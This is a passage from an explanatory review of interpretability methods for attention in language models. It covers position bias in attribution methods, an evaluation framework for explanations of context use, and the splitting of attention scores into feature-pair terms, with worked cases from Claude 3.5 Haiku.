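Both methods explained the same trained networks, so the difference between their explanations must come from the methods. It is harder to tell which method is right, because the output of a network trained on random labels could really depend on the first token. Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias to the methods, but their experiment shows only that the disagreement comes from the methods.

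In a second test, each input had three sentences, and the model had to recognise whether they described causes and effects. The researchers used every set in all six orders, so each sentence appeared equally often in each position. BERT and ModernBERT solved this task almost perfectly. The explanations for BERT still gave slightly more weight to the last sentence, while those for ModernBERT were mostly more even.

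*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses cases where the source of the answer is known. For example, a prompt might contain one passage that places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara and another that says Calgary. If the model answers "Calgary", it presumably used the second passage, so a good explanation should rank that passage higher.

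Four methods were tested on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Two of them, ablation and integrated gradients, measure sensitivity. Ablation replaces one token at a time, and integrated gradients start from an input of padding tokens. The other two methods read the attention weights of a single head. One uses an influential head from the last layer, and the other, MechLight, uses the head that contributes most to the chosen answer relative to its rival.

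In long passages, ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage even when the answer came from the first, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier passage even when the answer came from the second. The pattern remained when the passages swapped places, so their content can't explain it.

If two methods give opposite results for the same model and answer, at least one is wrong about the source, though each may still measure something real. The later passage is closer to the question, so changing its tokens could disturb the output more, even if the answer comes from the first passage. Sun and colleagues suggest that both the models and the methods contribute to the preferences, but they have not separated the two effects.

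The choice of head made a large difference. When the prompt contained two passages, the researchers measured how high each method ranked the answer token, on a scale where 1 means always first. MechLight scored 0.526 and the other attention-based method 0.162, although both display one head's attention weights. Integrated gradients scored 0.436. A map from the right head can therefore be more useful than integrated gradients, but MechLight only works when the competing answers are known in advance.

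### Splitting a score into pairs of features

All these methods treat an attention weight as given and ask what it explains. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the weight itself. Their method, developed at Anthropic, starts from the score that enters the softmax. Leaving out the division by √d, the score between positions i and j is

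s = xᵢᵀWxⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two positions and W combines the head's query and key matrices.

A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "first name" or "correct answer". Only a few features are active at any position. The rewritten vectors are

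xᵢ = Σₘ fₘ + b + eᵢ

xⱼ = Σₙ gₙ + b + eⱼ

Here fₘ and gₙ are the active features, b is a constant vector, and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Substituting both sums into the formula for s gives one term for every pair of parts:

s = Σₘₙ fₘᵀWgₙ + (terms with b) + (terms with e)

The terms add up exactly to the score, and researchers can rank them from largest to smallest. If the model normalises its vectors first, the method replaces that step with a linear approximation for the given input.

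In one worked case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had to choose the year the Second World War ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It correctly answered "B". An attention map shows that certain heads attend to option B, but it can't show whether they do so because the option is correct or because it is in the middle.

Splitting the score shows that a feature for "correct answer" at option B raises it. Part of this effect comes from a feature at the last position that signals an upcoming multiple-choice answer. Another part comes from the constant vector at the last position, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions. Weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B and strengthening it at one of the wrong options shifted the model's answer.

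An invented example shows how such a split could separate content from position:

| Part of the score | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with "correct answer" | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Part that depends only on distance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total score | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Attention weight | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

In the map, the head attends much more to B than to the other options. Without the first row, the weights would be about 0.24, 0.29 and 0.48, so the head also favors the nearest option, but its attention to the correct answer hides this bias here. If the model couldn't identify the answer, the bias could determine where the head attends.

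### When attention does change the answer

In another case, the same method led to an intervention that reversed the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match and another group that does so when they don't. The same pattern on an attention map can therefore support either answer, depending on the head.

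In one experiment, researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, but only where it entered the queries of two groups of attention heads. Attention to "banana" fell in one group and rose in the other, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Unlike adding a constant to all function tokens, this intervention changed a specific piece of information in specific heads. The result is good evidence that attention can determine an answer when the intervention targets the relevant computation.

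A third case shows why weaker interventions can fail. After a sentence about "Aunt Sally", the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". Preventing this required changing the scores in 3 to 10% of all heads. When the attention of the other heads was kept fixed, fewer than half as many changes were enough. The other heads probably compensate for the changed ones when their attention is free to change.

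### Position inside the terms

The simple formula for s doesn't quite hold for models with RoPE, where the matrix between the two vectors depends on their distance:

s = xᵢᵀW(i − j)xⱼ

Position affects every term in the attention score, so the same pair of features can raise the score at one distance and lower it at another, even if no feature in the list represents position. Kamath and colleagues note that they have not yet studied how position affects the score, even for "Aunt Sally", where a model should prefer the most recent of several matching names.

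With RoPE, the constant vector b can give a head a positional preference that involves no features. Its contribution to the attention score is bᵀW(i − j)b, which depends only on distance, as in the second row of the invented example. Without RoPE, the contribution is bᵀWb, which is the same for all positions, apart from normalisation, and cancels in the softmax.

Terms that pair the constant vector on the query side with a feature on the key side also matter for position bias. They raise the scores of tokens with that feature, regardless of which token attends to them. GPT-2's query bias contributes to the attention sink in much the same way, and in Llama the direction that most queries share would probably appear in these terms. A list of only feature pairs would miss much of the sink.

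The method also explains attention scores rather than weights. A token may have a high weight because its own score is high or because the other tokens' scores are low, but the terms listed for that token show only the first reason. Researchers can calculate the terms for the other positions too, but they have to find the important ones by hand.

### An early head with three functions

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) applied the method to more heads of the same model. An earlier study had linked one of these, an early head, to measuring the width of a line of text, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, this head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

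In these last two cases, the head often attends to the token just before the current one, so on a map of a few examples it could easily be mistaken for a previous-token head. But its queries and keys form separate clusters for the three functions, which suggests that it responds to what the tokens are as well as to their positions.

An early head can also make a later head's attention look arbitrary. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in the middle layers attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The attention map doesn't show why, but the split score shows that this was partly because an Ivory Coast feature interacted with a Zambian feature at "a". A head in a previous layer had copied the Zambian feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

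Even a complete list of terms for one example doesn't give a general rule. For the early head, the list for a year pairs a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986.
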